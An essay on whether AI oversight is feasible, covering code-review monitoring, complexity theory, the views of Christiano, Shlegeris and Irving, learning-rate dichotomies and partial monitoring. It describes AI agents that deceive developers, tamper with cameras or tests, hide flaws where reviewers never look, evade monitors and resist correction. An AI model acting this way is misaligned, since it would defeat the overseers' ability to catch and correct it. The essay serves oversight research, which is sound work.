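# Sharp Dichotomies and Smooth Gradations in Claims About the Feasibility of AI Oversight

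## What it means for oversight to be feasible

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system's outputs or actions are acceptable, and using that judgment to train, correct or stop the system. The overseer may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure, and usually has less time, knowledge or computing power than the system it oversees. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) describes the hard version of the problem, scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

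Researchers disagree about whether AI oversight is feasible, and about whether feasibility is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Some treat it like a problem in theoretical computer science, where a proof often shows that a task is either feasible or infeasible. For others, more review improves accuracy, and feasibility depends on how much review a developer can afford.

### A code change under review

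The discussion under Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) gives a good working example. A developer asks an AI agent to add a feature to a large codebase. The agent writes the code, tests it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage) and submits the change. Someone then has to rate the work and decide whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it opens a security hole. Suppose the change is 4,000 lines long.

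Oversight covers this whole process, including the developer's response to the verdict, which may be to accept the change, send it back, use the rating as a training signal, or shut the agent down. Monitoring is narrower. It means watching what the agent does as it works and raising an alarm when something looks wrong, without necessarily knowing why. In the example from the discussion under the post, a trusted model reads the agent's code before the code runs, and a person looks at whatever the model finds suspicious. Explanation means giving an account, in a form the reviewer can check, of how the 4,000 lines produce the new feature or how the agent's neural network came to produce those lines. Monitoring can succeed where explanation fails, since an alarm about a connection to an unknown server is useful even if nobody understands the code that opened it.

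The reviewer does not need to match the agent's skill. A participant in the same discussion argues that the human needs to know only how good the submitted version of the feature is, not the best way to write it.

### The parts of a feasibility claim

"People can oversee coding agents" is too vague to be true or false. An engineer who wrote the surrounding code will catch flaws that a newly hired contractor misses, so the claim needs an overseer. It needs a class of systems too, since an agent that makes honest mistakes leaves different traces from one that hides a flaw on purpose. Two hours of attention and two months of it are different budgets and give different answers. And the claim needs an error tolerance, ε, which here is the share of harmful changes that the procedure may let through. (A reviewer who rejects everything lets nothing through, so a serious claim also limits false alarms.)

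That still leaves open whether the guarantee is for the worst case or the average case. An average-case claim concerns changes drawn from a stated distribution, such as last year's submissions. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes a year, ten of them harmful, and reviewers miss 5% of the harmful ones. The developer should expect one harmful change to get through every two years. But suppose the reviewers missed those changes because the flaws were in the build scripts, which they never open. The 5% rate is correct for the changes it was measured on, but an agent that has noticed this habit can put every flaw in the build scripts, where reviewers will miss 100% of them.

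Oversight with budget B and tolerance ε is feasible in the worst case if some procedure uses at most B per change and, for every system in the class and every change x the system might submit, gives a wrong verdict on x with probability at most ε. The average-case version replaces "every change x" with "a change x drawn from the distribution D". Denying the worst-case claim requires showing that every procedure within the budget, including those nobody has thought of, gives a wrong verdict with probability above ε for some system and some change.

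### Three meanings of "sharp"

People who call the limits of oversight sharp may have quite different things in mind.

One kind of sharp dichotomy is a classification with no intermediate classes. A dichotomy theorem states that every problem in a defined family falls into one of two classes, and a trichotomy theorem has three. An example is the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured so that neighbouring countries differ. With two colours, a computer can decide this quickly. With three, the problem is among the hardest in the class NP, which the next part defines. With four or more, the colouring is always possible, by the four-colour theorem. No number of colours gives a problem of intermediate difficulty. Difficulty also does not rise steadily with the number of colours, so such a classification does not imply that problems become harder past some point.

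A threshold is a value of some parameter, such as the capability gap between the agent and its reviewer, at which behaviour changes. The change may span a wide or narrow range of values, called the transition window. In mathematics, a threshold is sharp if this window shrinks as the system grows. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, made a threshold claim in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argued that AI progress lets models take on harder tasks while the level of difficulty people can reliably evaluate stays the same, so training on human feedback should begin to fail around the point where task difficulty passes that level. This is a good reason to expect such a point, but it doesn't establish how wide the transition window is. Human reliability might decline slowly over a wide range of difficulty.

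"Sharp" can also describe the line between what is possible and impossible in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, so no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever leaks a password. More resources would not change this. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow likens neural networks to the programs in these theorems, since people mostly learn what a network does by looking at its inputs and outputs. But the theorems only rule out a procedure that works for every program. A reviewer may still understand a particular change, or reject any change too tangled to analyse. Published proofs that certifying AI models is impossible likewise hold only for the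 models and procedures they consider.

Feasibility can also be described by a continuous curve of accuracy against review time. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer who spends h hours on a harmful change misses the flaw with probability e^(−h/10). The miss rate is then 82% after two hours, 37% after ten, 5% after thirty and 1% after forty-six. If a manager requires a miss rate of at most ε = 5%, oversight is infeasible with ten hours of review and feasible with thirty. Much of the apparent sharpness in claims about oversight could come from applying a fixed requirement to a smooth curve.

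*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) puts a claim of this continuous kind in a usable form by specifying the parties and the scale. It models oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gives each player an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for its strength at the game. The score is flat while a player is too weak to do the task at all, rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once the player has nothing left to gain. The probability of successful oversight then depends on both players' abilities, in a relationship that has bends but no sudden drop.

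### Growth rates and complexity classes

Smooth curves can still differ greatly in how many hours they require. If the miss rate fell as 1/√h instead of e^(−h/10), reaching 5% would take 400 hours and reaching 1% would take 10,000. Computer scientists classify such differences by how the work required grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial if the work stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each unit added to n multiplies the work by a constant factor, as with 2ⁿ.

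Suppose the 4,000-line change depends on n on/off configuration switches, and the reviewer worries about a back door that opens only at certain combinations of settings. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ tests. At a million tests a second, 30 switches take about 18 minutes and 60 switches take more than 36,000 years. A method that needed n³ steps would finish either job in under a second at the same rate.

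Four classes of yes-or-no problems come up throughout the theory of oversight, and all of them have a version in terms of switches.

| Class | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Does the back door open at this particular setting? |
| NP | Each "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time check can confirm | Does it open at any setting? |
| coNP | Each "no" has such a proof | Is it closed at every setting? |
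| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | If an attacker and a defender set the switches in turn, can the attacker always get in? |

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Theorems about debate between AI systems under ideal conditions involve PSPACE because of the alternating moves in the last row.

The NP row contains the main theoretical reason for optimism about oversight. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) states it as "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." If somebody gives the reviewer a setting that opens the back door, one test confirms it. But whether checking is easier than finding depends on what the reviewer wants to check, and that is usually the coNP question of whether the change is safe. A single bad setting refutes the claim that it is safe, but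 nobody knows a general way to write a short, checkable proof that all 2ⁿ settings are harmless.

A reduction converts any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, in polynomial time, so a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which is to decide whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, among them three-colouring a map, planning a shortest tour of cities and finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. Either all of them have fast algorithms or none does, and which of these is true is the question of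 whether P equals NP, which was still open in December 2026.

The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. Rewriting the back-door question as a SAT formula shows that the review is no harder than SAT. Showing that it is at least as hard requires turning every SAT formula into a code change whose safety depends on whether the formula is satisfiable. Even that result concerns only the worst case. Programs now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and Fortnow tells students to treat NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, though textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

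### Christiano: solve it, or find out why not

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher behind several of the main proposals for scalable oversight, argued in 2021 that we should expect a clean answer. He wants a training method that is competitive with ordinary training and for which nobody can tell a plausible story where the AI ends up deceiving its developers and resisting correction. He alternates between proposing a method and inventing a story in which it fails, and one plausible story is enough to rule the method out. In one such story, people rate predicted video of the outcomes of an AI's plans. The AI understands the world better than they do, and its search finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, because tampered footage looks better than any real outcome. In the code example, the equivalent is a change that makes the test suite report success. His subject is alignment in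 general, but stories like this one concern oversight because the overseers cannot tell a good result from a convincing fake.

Christiano uses this worst-case standard partly for practical reasons. Thinking of one failure takes less time than working out how a method typically behaves. Simple, extreme cases are also easier to reason about, and a method that handles them has a good chance of working whatever future AI looks like. He is also optimistic because he has observed that people in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often manage either to solve a problem or to see clearly why they cannot. He thinks of the "real" alignment problem as messy and practical, and of the worst-case version as more like a theory problem. If so, even a failed search should produce a specific hard case and some explanation of why it is hard. He put the chance of finding a strategy that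 looks as if it works at 25–50%.

Christiano thinks the task may be impossible, and its feasibility is one of his biggest worries about the approach. He says worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks problems that hard are rare. He also considers the problem statement very imprecise, because nobody has defined a "plausible story". He expects to end up with persuasive arguments that have survived years of attempts to break them, rather than a proof of safety. Even if a method works on paper, he expects a question of degree to remain, because the resources it needs would still have to be measured, and it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the alternative.

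Christiano put the expectation more strongly in an online exchange, saying that for a given approach to building AI, there is probably either a general recipe for making the result aligned or a design that resists alignment and an argument for why it does. A sceptical reader did not see why one of the two had to be true, and added that showing one design to be hopeless would not rule out every competitive aligned system. Christiano weakened his claim about how much extra work the recipe would require, from a constant amount to an amount that grows more slowly than the project itself, and agreed that some research programmes might have no recipe.

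There is some recent evidence on how often theory problems end in a solution or an explanation. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those the company gave it. This low rate in a single pass is only weak evidence against Christiano, because problems that are still open have resisted earlier attempts, and several of the solved ones had looked out of reach. The larger doubt is whether his problem, worst-case alignment, belongs in that group, because it does not yet have a statement precise enough for a proof to settle, as those 372 did.

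In 2016, Christiano warned that claims that nobody can solve a problem are very hard to get right, because they have to hold against every possible way of solving it. He compared them to claims that nobody can break into a given computer system. He was responding to researchers who thought it was probably infeasible to align AI built with existing techniques, but his warning also applies to pessimists about oversight. He found no argument for the researchers' view that came near the rigour it would need, though he did not conclude that the problem was solvable. He argued that if alignment is infeasible, that is extremely important and good evidence for it would be worth having, because safety would then have to come from coordination among developers.

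In October 2026, AI systems refuted three claims of this form. Bill Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, published notes he had written two years earlier on three widely held beliefs that faster algorithms do not exist. The first was that 3SUM, finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, could not be solved in time with an exponent below the 2 in n². The second was that the exponent in n³ could not be lowered for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The third was the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Gasarch's evidence for each was mainly that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm. Anthropic's AI then found algorithms for the first two problems with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, and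 OpenAI's AI refuted the third belief.

These were conjectures, whereas a proved impossibility rules out every method within its assumptions. The episode therefore mostly counts against pessimism based on failed attempts, which is the usual kind in discussions of oversight. It also shows that disproving a sharp claim can change little in practice. For a list of a million numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in the memory of any computer. Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for the tour-planning problem, because the reduction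 to 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Shlegeris: the cost of each review

Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the main reason for scalable oversight is that human time is limited. An AI takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they cannot spend that long on all of them. The purpose of oversight techniques is then to get better judgments from the same amount of human time, or the same judgments from less. Shlegeris also accepts the more usual reason, that an AI's actions may have properties no human could ever understand, but considers it less central.

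The invented figures from earlier show how this works. With 20,000 reviewer-hours a year for 10,000 changes, each change gets two hours, and about eight of the ten harmful ones get through. Any single change could have had thirty hours and a 5% miss rate, but giving thirty hours to all of them would take fifteen times the budget. Now add a cheap monitor that flags 500 changes, nine of the harmful ones among them. Thirty hours on each flagged change comes to 15,000 hours, and only one or two harmful changes get through. The reviewers are no more able than before. (The monitor's hit rate has to survive an agent that is trying to avoid it, which is a large assumption.)

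Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between "we can't afford to oversee it" and "we could never oversee it" disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since checking some of them would take more than the AI project's entire budget. He thinks the distinction still matters in practice because he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it would escape the review it actually gets. Anyone who expects a large capability gap between AI and people to open quickly has less reason to think the distinction matters.

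The cost view covers questions that a yes-or-no view leaves out. If larger models learn more from each training example, developers might do best to collect far fewer ratings than they do now and spend far more on rating each action. Researchers might be able to judge a few cases themselves, slowly and at great expense, even where they cannot do so routinely. Shlegeris also separates throughput from latency. A review process can be good enough but still produce too few verdicts, or take too long while the agent waits for permission to act.

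Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal to oversee AI through debate, replied "+1 to the quantitative story" (recorded in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*). He cited work on debate that he called the purest quantitative situation, and also obfuscated arguments, an obstacle he associated with adding non-quantitative aspects back in. By 2026 he was giving more weight to the non-quantitative aspects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he expected "some notion of phase shift" between human-level AI and superintelligence, and pointed out that all existing data come from below it. One of his reasons comes from the game of Go. A program that trains for long enough against a fixed, weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to strong players. An agent that trains against a fixed reviewer could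 likewise learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes. Irving called the boundary fuzzy and thought that good behaviour might or might not carry across it. He thinks none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale, and he wants theory to show which algorithms succeed and which fail against a given obstacle, which is close to what Christiano hoped for.

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast the reviewer hours needed grow as harmful actions get subtler. Suppose that catching a flaw takes one hour at first, and that each step of subtlety doubles the time. A reviewer with two hours per change can then catch flaws one step subtler, and one who spends all 20,000 hours on a single change can catch flaws about fourteen steps subtler. Only thirteen steps separate the limit of routine review from the limit of the whole budget, and a moderate improvement in the agent could cross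 them. If the hours grow only with the square of subtlety, the same increase in budget is enough to catch flaws a hundred times as subtle, so money and better tools decide the outcome over a wide range. Shlegeris suggests experiments on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources behind it, for example in auditing code for backdoors.

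## Learning theory: why error falls at only a few rates

A developer who can't spend thirty hours reviewing every code change can instead have reviewers label a sample of changes as harmful or harmless, then train a program on those labels to judge the rest. Statistical learning theory studies how many labels such a program needs. Its central theorems divide learning problems into a few classes by how fast error falls as examples accumulate, and prove that no problem lies between the classes.

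The standard model is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It starts with a class of candidate rules, each of which assigns 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless) to every possible case. The learner receives n labelled cases, drawn independently from a distribution P, and outputs a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case from P. For now, suppose that the class contains a perfect rule, or at least rules with error arbitrarily close to zero. Learning theorists call this the realizable setting.

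### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of rules shatters a set of cases if every way of labelling those cases with 0s and 1s matches some rule in the class. The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

Suppose each rule flags the changes whose length falls within some interval. Given two changes, of 100 and 500 lines, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so all four labellings are possible. If a third change has 900 lines, no interval covers 100 and 900 without covering 500, so no rule gives the labelling 1, 0, 1. The same is true of any three lengths, so intervals have VC dimension 2. Rules with a single cut-off ("flag everything from t lines upwards") have dimension 1, and the class of all possible rules has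 infinite dimension.

The gap between finite and infinite dimension comes from the number of ways a class can label n cases. On 20 different lengths, intervals produce only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the largest number of labellings that a class produces on n cases is either 2ⁿ for every n or at most polynomial in n, so no class grows at a rate in between, such as 2^√n. A rule with error above ε fits n random examples by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability shrinks exponentially, so if the class produces only polynomially many labellings, a rule that fits enough examples very probably has error at most ε.

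If the dimension is infinite, the learner can fail at any sample size n. There is always a shattered set of 2n cases, and we can suppose they are all equally likely. The learner sees at most half of them. The labels of the rest could be anything, so it can do no better than guess on those, and its average error is at least a quarter.

Even when the dimension d is finite, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it, and a construction in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows why. The construction takes a shattered set of d + 1 cases, gives one of them probability 1 − 4ε, and divides the remaining 4ε equally among the other d. Most examples repeat the common case and add no information. To bring the error down to ε, the learner has to see about half of the rare cases, which takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε. Steve Hanneke proved in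 *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) that this number is also enough, apart from a constant factor and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Earlier methods needed an extra factor of log(1/ε), as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts. So if a guarantee has to cover every distribution, the error after n examples either falls as d/n or is not guaranteed to fall at all.

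### When an adversary chooses the cases

An agent that looks for its reviewer's blind spots won't choose its cases at random. In online learning, an adversary picks each case, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the true label. The only restriction is that some rule in the class must fit all the labels revealed so far.

The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes the adversary can force. A Littlestone tree has a case at each node and two branches below it, for the labels 0 and 1, and every path down the tree matches some rule in the class. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes by walking down it and always revealing the label that the learner did not predict. If d is the dimension, the learner can also limit its mistakes to d. For any case, at least one of the two labels would leave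 surviving rules with a smaller dimension. If the learner predicts the other label, each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

Cut-off rules have VC dimension 1, but on a continuous scale their Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary can ask about the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might lie, contradict the learner's answer, and repeat this in the remaining half forever. With 1,000 possible cut-offs, a learner that follows the majority of those not yet ruled out makes at most nine mistakes. The order of the cases matters just as much. In *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024), a learner that chooses the order makes at most two mistakes, even on the continuous scale. Researchers have extended this approach to regret, which counts mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class, and to debate, where *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026)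 defines a similar dimension.

### One distribution at a time

The VC guarantee covers all distributions at once, so the worst distribution can change as n grows. Suppose a fraction p of changes contains a certain flaw, and a judge lets the flaw through until it has seen an example of it. The judge's expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially for any fixed p. But for each n, the error is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/n. A developer whose p stays fixed therefore sees error fall exponentially, but can promise only a 1/n rate if the guarantee has to hold for every p.

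*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) works out how fast error can fall as the number of examples, n, grows and the distribution stays fixed. A class is learnable at rate R if a single algorithm has error at most C·R(cn) on every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. In PAC learning, the same constants must work for all distributions. The paper proves that every class with at least three rules has one of three best rates: exponential (e^(−n)), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow. When the best rate is arbitrarily slow, the error still goes to zero, but for every algorithm and every rate, however slow, some distribution keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

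Two kinds of infinite tree determine a class's rate. A class with no infinite Littlestone tree has an exponential rate. One example is the class of rules that reject any change touching at least t files, where t is a whole number. This class has Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one. If the root is a 40-file change, for example, the branch where that change is harmful leaves only the cut-offs up to 40, so that side of the tree has to end. The same argument works for any other number at the root.

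The rate is linear if the class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL (Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone) tree. Cut-offs on a continuous suspicion score are an example, because the interval containing the cut-off can always be halved again. In a VCL tree, the root holds one case, each node at the next level holds two, then three, and so on, with a branch for every way of labelling a node's cases. A path down the tree therefore passes through larger and larger shattered sets.

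A class with an infinite VCL tree has arbitrarily slow rates. The simplest example is the class of all possible rules on a numbered list of cases. A learner can only memorise the cases, but its error may still fall quickly for some distributions of them. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) studies the same model learner in two environments. When there are K equally common kinds of case, the learner's error after D examples is e^(−D/K). When the frequencies of the kinds follow a power law, as word frequencies do, the error also follows a power law.

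A class can also have infinite VC dimension and still be learnable at the exponential rate. Bousquet and colleagues give an example that can be recast as code review. In an endless list of repositories, the k-th holds k files, and all harmful files lie in one unknown repository, in any pattern. The possible rules shatter every repository, however large, so no single guarantee can cover all distributions. If the distribution is fixed, though, the first harmful file to turn up identifies the repository and leaves finitely many patterns. The class is therefore unlearnable if one guarantee must hold for all distributions, but learnable at the fastest possible rate if the distribution is fixed. Which result applies to a judge of AI systems depends on whether the distribution of cases stays fixed while the judge learns, and it won't if developers keep training the agent against the judge.

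### Why no rate lies between

The theory of infinite games explains the gaps between the three rates. In the game behind the Littlestone tree, an adversary names a case in each round and the learner assigns it a label. The learner wins if at some point no rule in the class fits all the labels assigned so far, and the adversary wins if the game goes on forever. Gale and Stewart proved that one of the two players has a winning strategy in any game of this kind. An infinite Littlestone tree is a winning strategy for the adversary.

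If the learner has the winning strategy, it can predict the opposite of the label the strategy would assign, and it will make only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of cases. This does not yet give a rate, because on random data nobody knows when the last mistake will come. Bousquet and colleagues get a rate by having predictors vote. For some batch size, a predictor trained on one batch is perfect with probability above three quarters. Their algorithm estimates this size from the data, trains a predictor on each batch, and takes the majority vote. With 100 batches, the chance that half or more of the predictors are imperfect is less than 1 in 200,000, and it falls exponentially as batches are added. So any class that allows a learner to eventually become perfect can be learned exponentially fast, which rules out a best rate such as e^(−√n).

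If the adversary has the winning strategy, error cannot fall faster than 1/n. A coin flip at each node determines a random path down the infinite tree, and the nodes along it have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A thousand examples reach about ten levels down. The next node has a probability of roughly one in 2,000, and the learner has not seen the coin flip that determines its label. In general, the first unseen node after n examples has probability of order 1/n. The full proof gives a single distribution on which the error is at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

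A similar game, in which the adversary names increasingly large groups of cases, separates 1/n from the slower rates. If there is no infinite VCL tree, the learner eventually finds a number k such that it can rule out at least one labelling of any k cases. The problem then behaves like one with VC dimension below k, and error falls as 1/n. If there is an infinite VCL tree, the adversary can spread probability over the growing shattered sets so that error falls arbitrarily slowly.

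### How the list changes with the question

The three rates apply when the distribution is fixed, the problem is realizable and the algorithm is the best possible. Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi (2022), in *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework*, found the same three rates for problems with more than two labels, as long as the number of labels is bounded. Other changes to the setup give a different list of rates.

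Developers usually train a model by minimising its error on the training examples. The idealised version is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks any rule in the class that fits the examples best. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) proves that when ERM learns at all, its error falls at one of four rates: e^(−n), 1/n, (log n)/n or arbitrarily slow.

The extra rate appears with rules that each flag exactly one case. Suppose nothing is harmful. ERM still has to output a rule from the class, so it flags a case it hasn't seen, at worst the most common of these. Seeing each of m equally likely cases takes about m log m draws, so after n draws a case with probability of order (log n)/n can still be unseen. A learner allowed to flag nothing makes no error here. For cut-offs on the number of files, the best rate is e^(−n) but ERM's is 1/n, for a similar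 reason. If the examples contain no harmful changes, ERM may reject everything larger than the largest change it has seen. For some other classes the best rate is exponential while ERM can be arbitrarily slow, so a fast best rate for a class doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will achieve it.

The list of possible rates changes again when theorists drop the assumption of a near-perfect rule. In this agnostic setting, they measure excess error, the error beyond that of the best rule in the class. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found four possible rates, and Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found three for ERM.

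| Distribution | Near-perfect rule in the class? | Algorithm | Possible rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst for each n | Yes | Best | 1/n, or no learning |
| Worst for each n | No | Best | 1/√n, or no learning |
| Fixed | Yes | Best | e^(−n), 1/n, arbitrarily slow |
| Fixed | Yes | ERM | e^(−n), 1/n, (log n)/n, arbitrarily slow |
| Fixed | No | Best | e^(−n), e^(−o(n)), o(1/√n), arbitrarily slow |
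| Fixed | No | ERM | e^(−n), o(1/√n), arbitrarily slow |

The rate e^(−o(n)) means that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to an exponential rate without reaching it. The rate o(1/√n) means that error falls faster than 1/√n on every distribution, but how much faster can't be fixed in advance. The same two trees still separate the infinite classes in Hanneke and Moran's theorem, and only finite classes reach e^(−n). The divisions between classes remain sharp, though two of the four "rates" are now families of curves.

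Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, took the approach outside classification. A seller offers one item to one buyer at a fixed price, after seeing what n earlier buyers were willing to pay. The error is the gap between the best possible expected revenue and the revenue at the chosen price. Some algorithm closes this gap eventually for every distribution of buyers. If the best revenue is finite but no single price attains it, the rate is arbitrarily slow. If some price does attain it, the rate depends on which values buyers can have:

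- Finitely many values give e^(−n).
- An unlimited set of separated values, such as whole cents, allows e^(−o(n)).
- Values anywhere in a bounded range give o(1/√n).
- With no restriction on the values, algorithms can come as close to 1/√n as anyone likes.

When buyers' values are in whole cents, choosing the price that would have earned most from past buyers can fail however much data the seller has. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, a buyer values the item at 4^k with probability proportional to 1/4^k for each k, and otherwise at 1. A price of 1 always sells and earns 1 per buyer, while every higher price earns at most half of that on average. But among 4^k buyers there is a fixed chance that two would pay 4^k, and in that sample the price 4^k seems to earn 2 per buyer. Such samples can mislead the seller at infinitely many sample sizes. An algorithm that favours lower prices,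 by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, avoids this error. Hanneke and colleagues call their classification near-complete for one item and one buyer, and leave sales to several buyers open.

### What the classification hides

A class of VC dimension 10 and a class of dimension one billion are both learnable, with error falling as 1/n. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) gives the best guaranteed error as a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n, where δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. If we ignore the constant and the small δ term, reaching 1% error requires about 1,000 labelled examples for dimension 10 and about 100 billion for dimension one billion. The reviewers in the earlier example, who label 10,000 changes a year, would need about five weeks to label the smaller set and ten million years to label the larger one.

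Dimensions this large are normal for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts the dimension of a network with W parameters and L layers at W·L·log W, up to a constant factor. For a billion parameters and 50 layers, that is more than a trillion. In practice, developers can adapt networks of this size into useful classifiers with thousands of labels, because real data are far from the worst case and the network has usually already learned from other data. The dimension therefore doesn't reliably predict how many labels a judge will need, although it does determine whether there is a guarantee that holds for all distributions.

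The rates for a fixed distribution have a related weakness. A judge that runs on a real computer has finitely many possible parameter settings, so its class of rules is finite and its rate is exponential, even under ERM and in the agnostic setting. The theorem puts every such judge in the fastest regime but doesn't specify when the fast decline begins. Suppose one judge has error e^(−n/1,000,000) and another has error 10/n. After 10,000 examples, the first is still wrong 99% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. The first becomes more accurate only after about 14 million examples, 1,400 times as many. Within any budget a developer could have, which judge is better depends on the constants.

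### What a developer training a judge would lack

The most favourable theorems apply only when the class contains a near-perfect rule. Hanneke and Xu consider this too restrictive for practice, and nobody has a reason to think that a given network can represent a rule that matches "harmful". Without such a rule, more examples can only bring the judge's error down to that of the best rule available. As *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) sets out, the number of examples needed for a uniform guarantee also grows faster, as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. For dimension 10 and an excess error of 1%, that raises the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000, or ten years of work for the same reviewers.

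The theorems also don't account for computing time. The algorithms of Bousquet and colleagues rely on winning strategies in infinite games, and their proofs put no limit on how long a computer would take to work out a move. Even ERM can require searching an enormous class for the rule that fits best.

Wrong labels are probably the most serious problem. The agnostic theorems allow them, but measure error against the labels the learner receives rather than the correct ones. In the earlier illustration, reviewers with two hours per change missed 82% of the harmful ones. A judge trained on their verdicts could have an excess error near zero and still pass most of the harmful changes. If the reviewers never open the build scripts, more labels from them will only train the judge to ignore build scripts more consistently.

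## What a monitor can learn from what it sees

The learning theorems assume that every case in the sample is labeled, but a monitor at work often gets no label. If it lets a code change through, people may never check whether the change was harmful, and if it blocks the change, nobody finds out what the change would have done. Only an inspection reveals the answer, and inspections cost money, so what the monitor learns depends on which changes it inspects.

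### Partial monitoring

The theory of partial monitoring covers repeated decisions of this kind. A game is defined by two tables, both known to the decision-maker in advance. The loss table lists the loss from each action under each possible outcome, and the feedback table lists the signal the decision-maker sees. An adversary secretly fixes the outcomes of all T rounds before the first one begins. In each round, the decision-maker chooses an action and sees the signal but not the loss.

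Suppose an overseer can allow a change, block it, or inspect it at cost k, and a wrong decision costs 1.

| Action | Loss if the change is harmful | Loss if it is harmless | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 1 | 0 | None |
| Block | 0 | 1 | None |
| Inspect | k | k | Harmful or harmless |

Inspection always reveals the truth here, so an overseer that inspects decides correctly and loses only k. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses essentially the same tables for a spam filter that can answer "don't know".

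Regret is the overseer's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. Suppose 300 of 1,000 changes are harmful and k, the loss from each inspection, is 0.4. The total loss would have been 300 from allowing everything, 400 from inspecting everything and 700 from blocking everything. An overseer with a total loss of 340 has a regret of 40. The minimax regret of a game is the expected regret of the best strategy against the worst sequence of outcomes.

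Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a classification theorem for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. As T grows, the minimax regret either stays at zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, so no game has regret that grows as, for example, T^0.6. The theorem took more than a decade to complete. In 2001 the best known guarantee for the harder games was T^(3/4). Researchers improved it to T^(2/3) in 2006, which ruled out T^(3/4) as a separate class, and showed that some games allow nothing better. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* left a possible logarithmic factor beside √T, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed.

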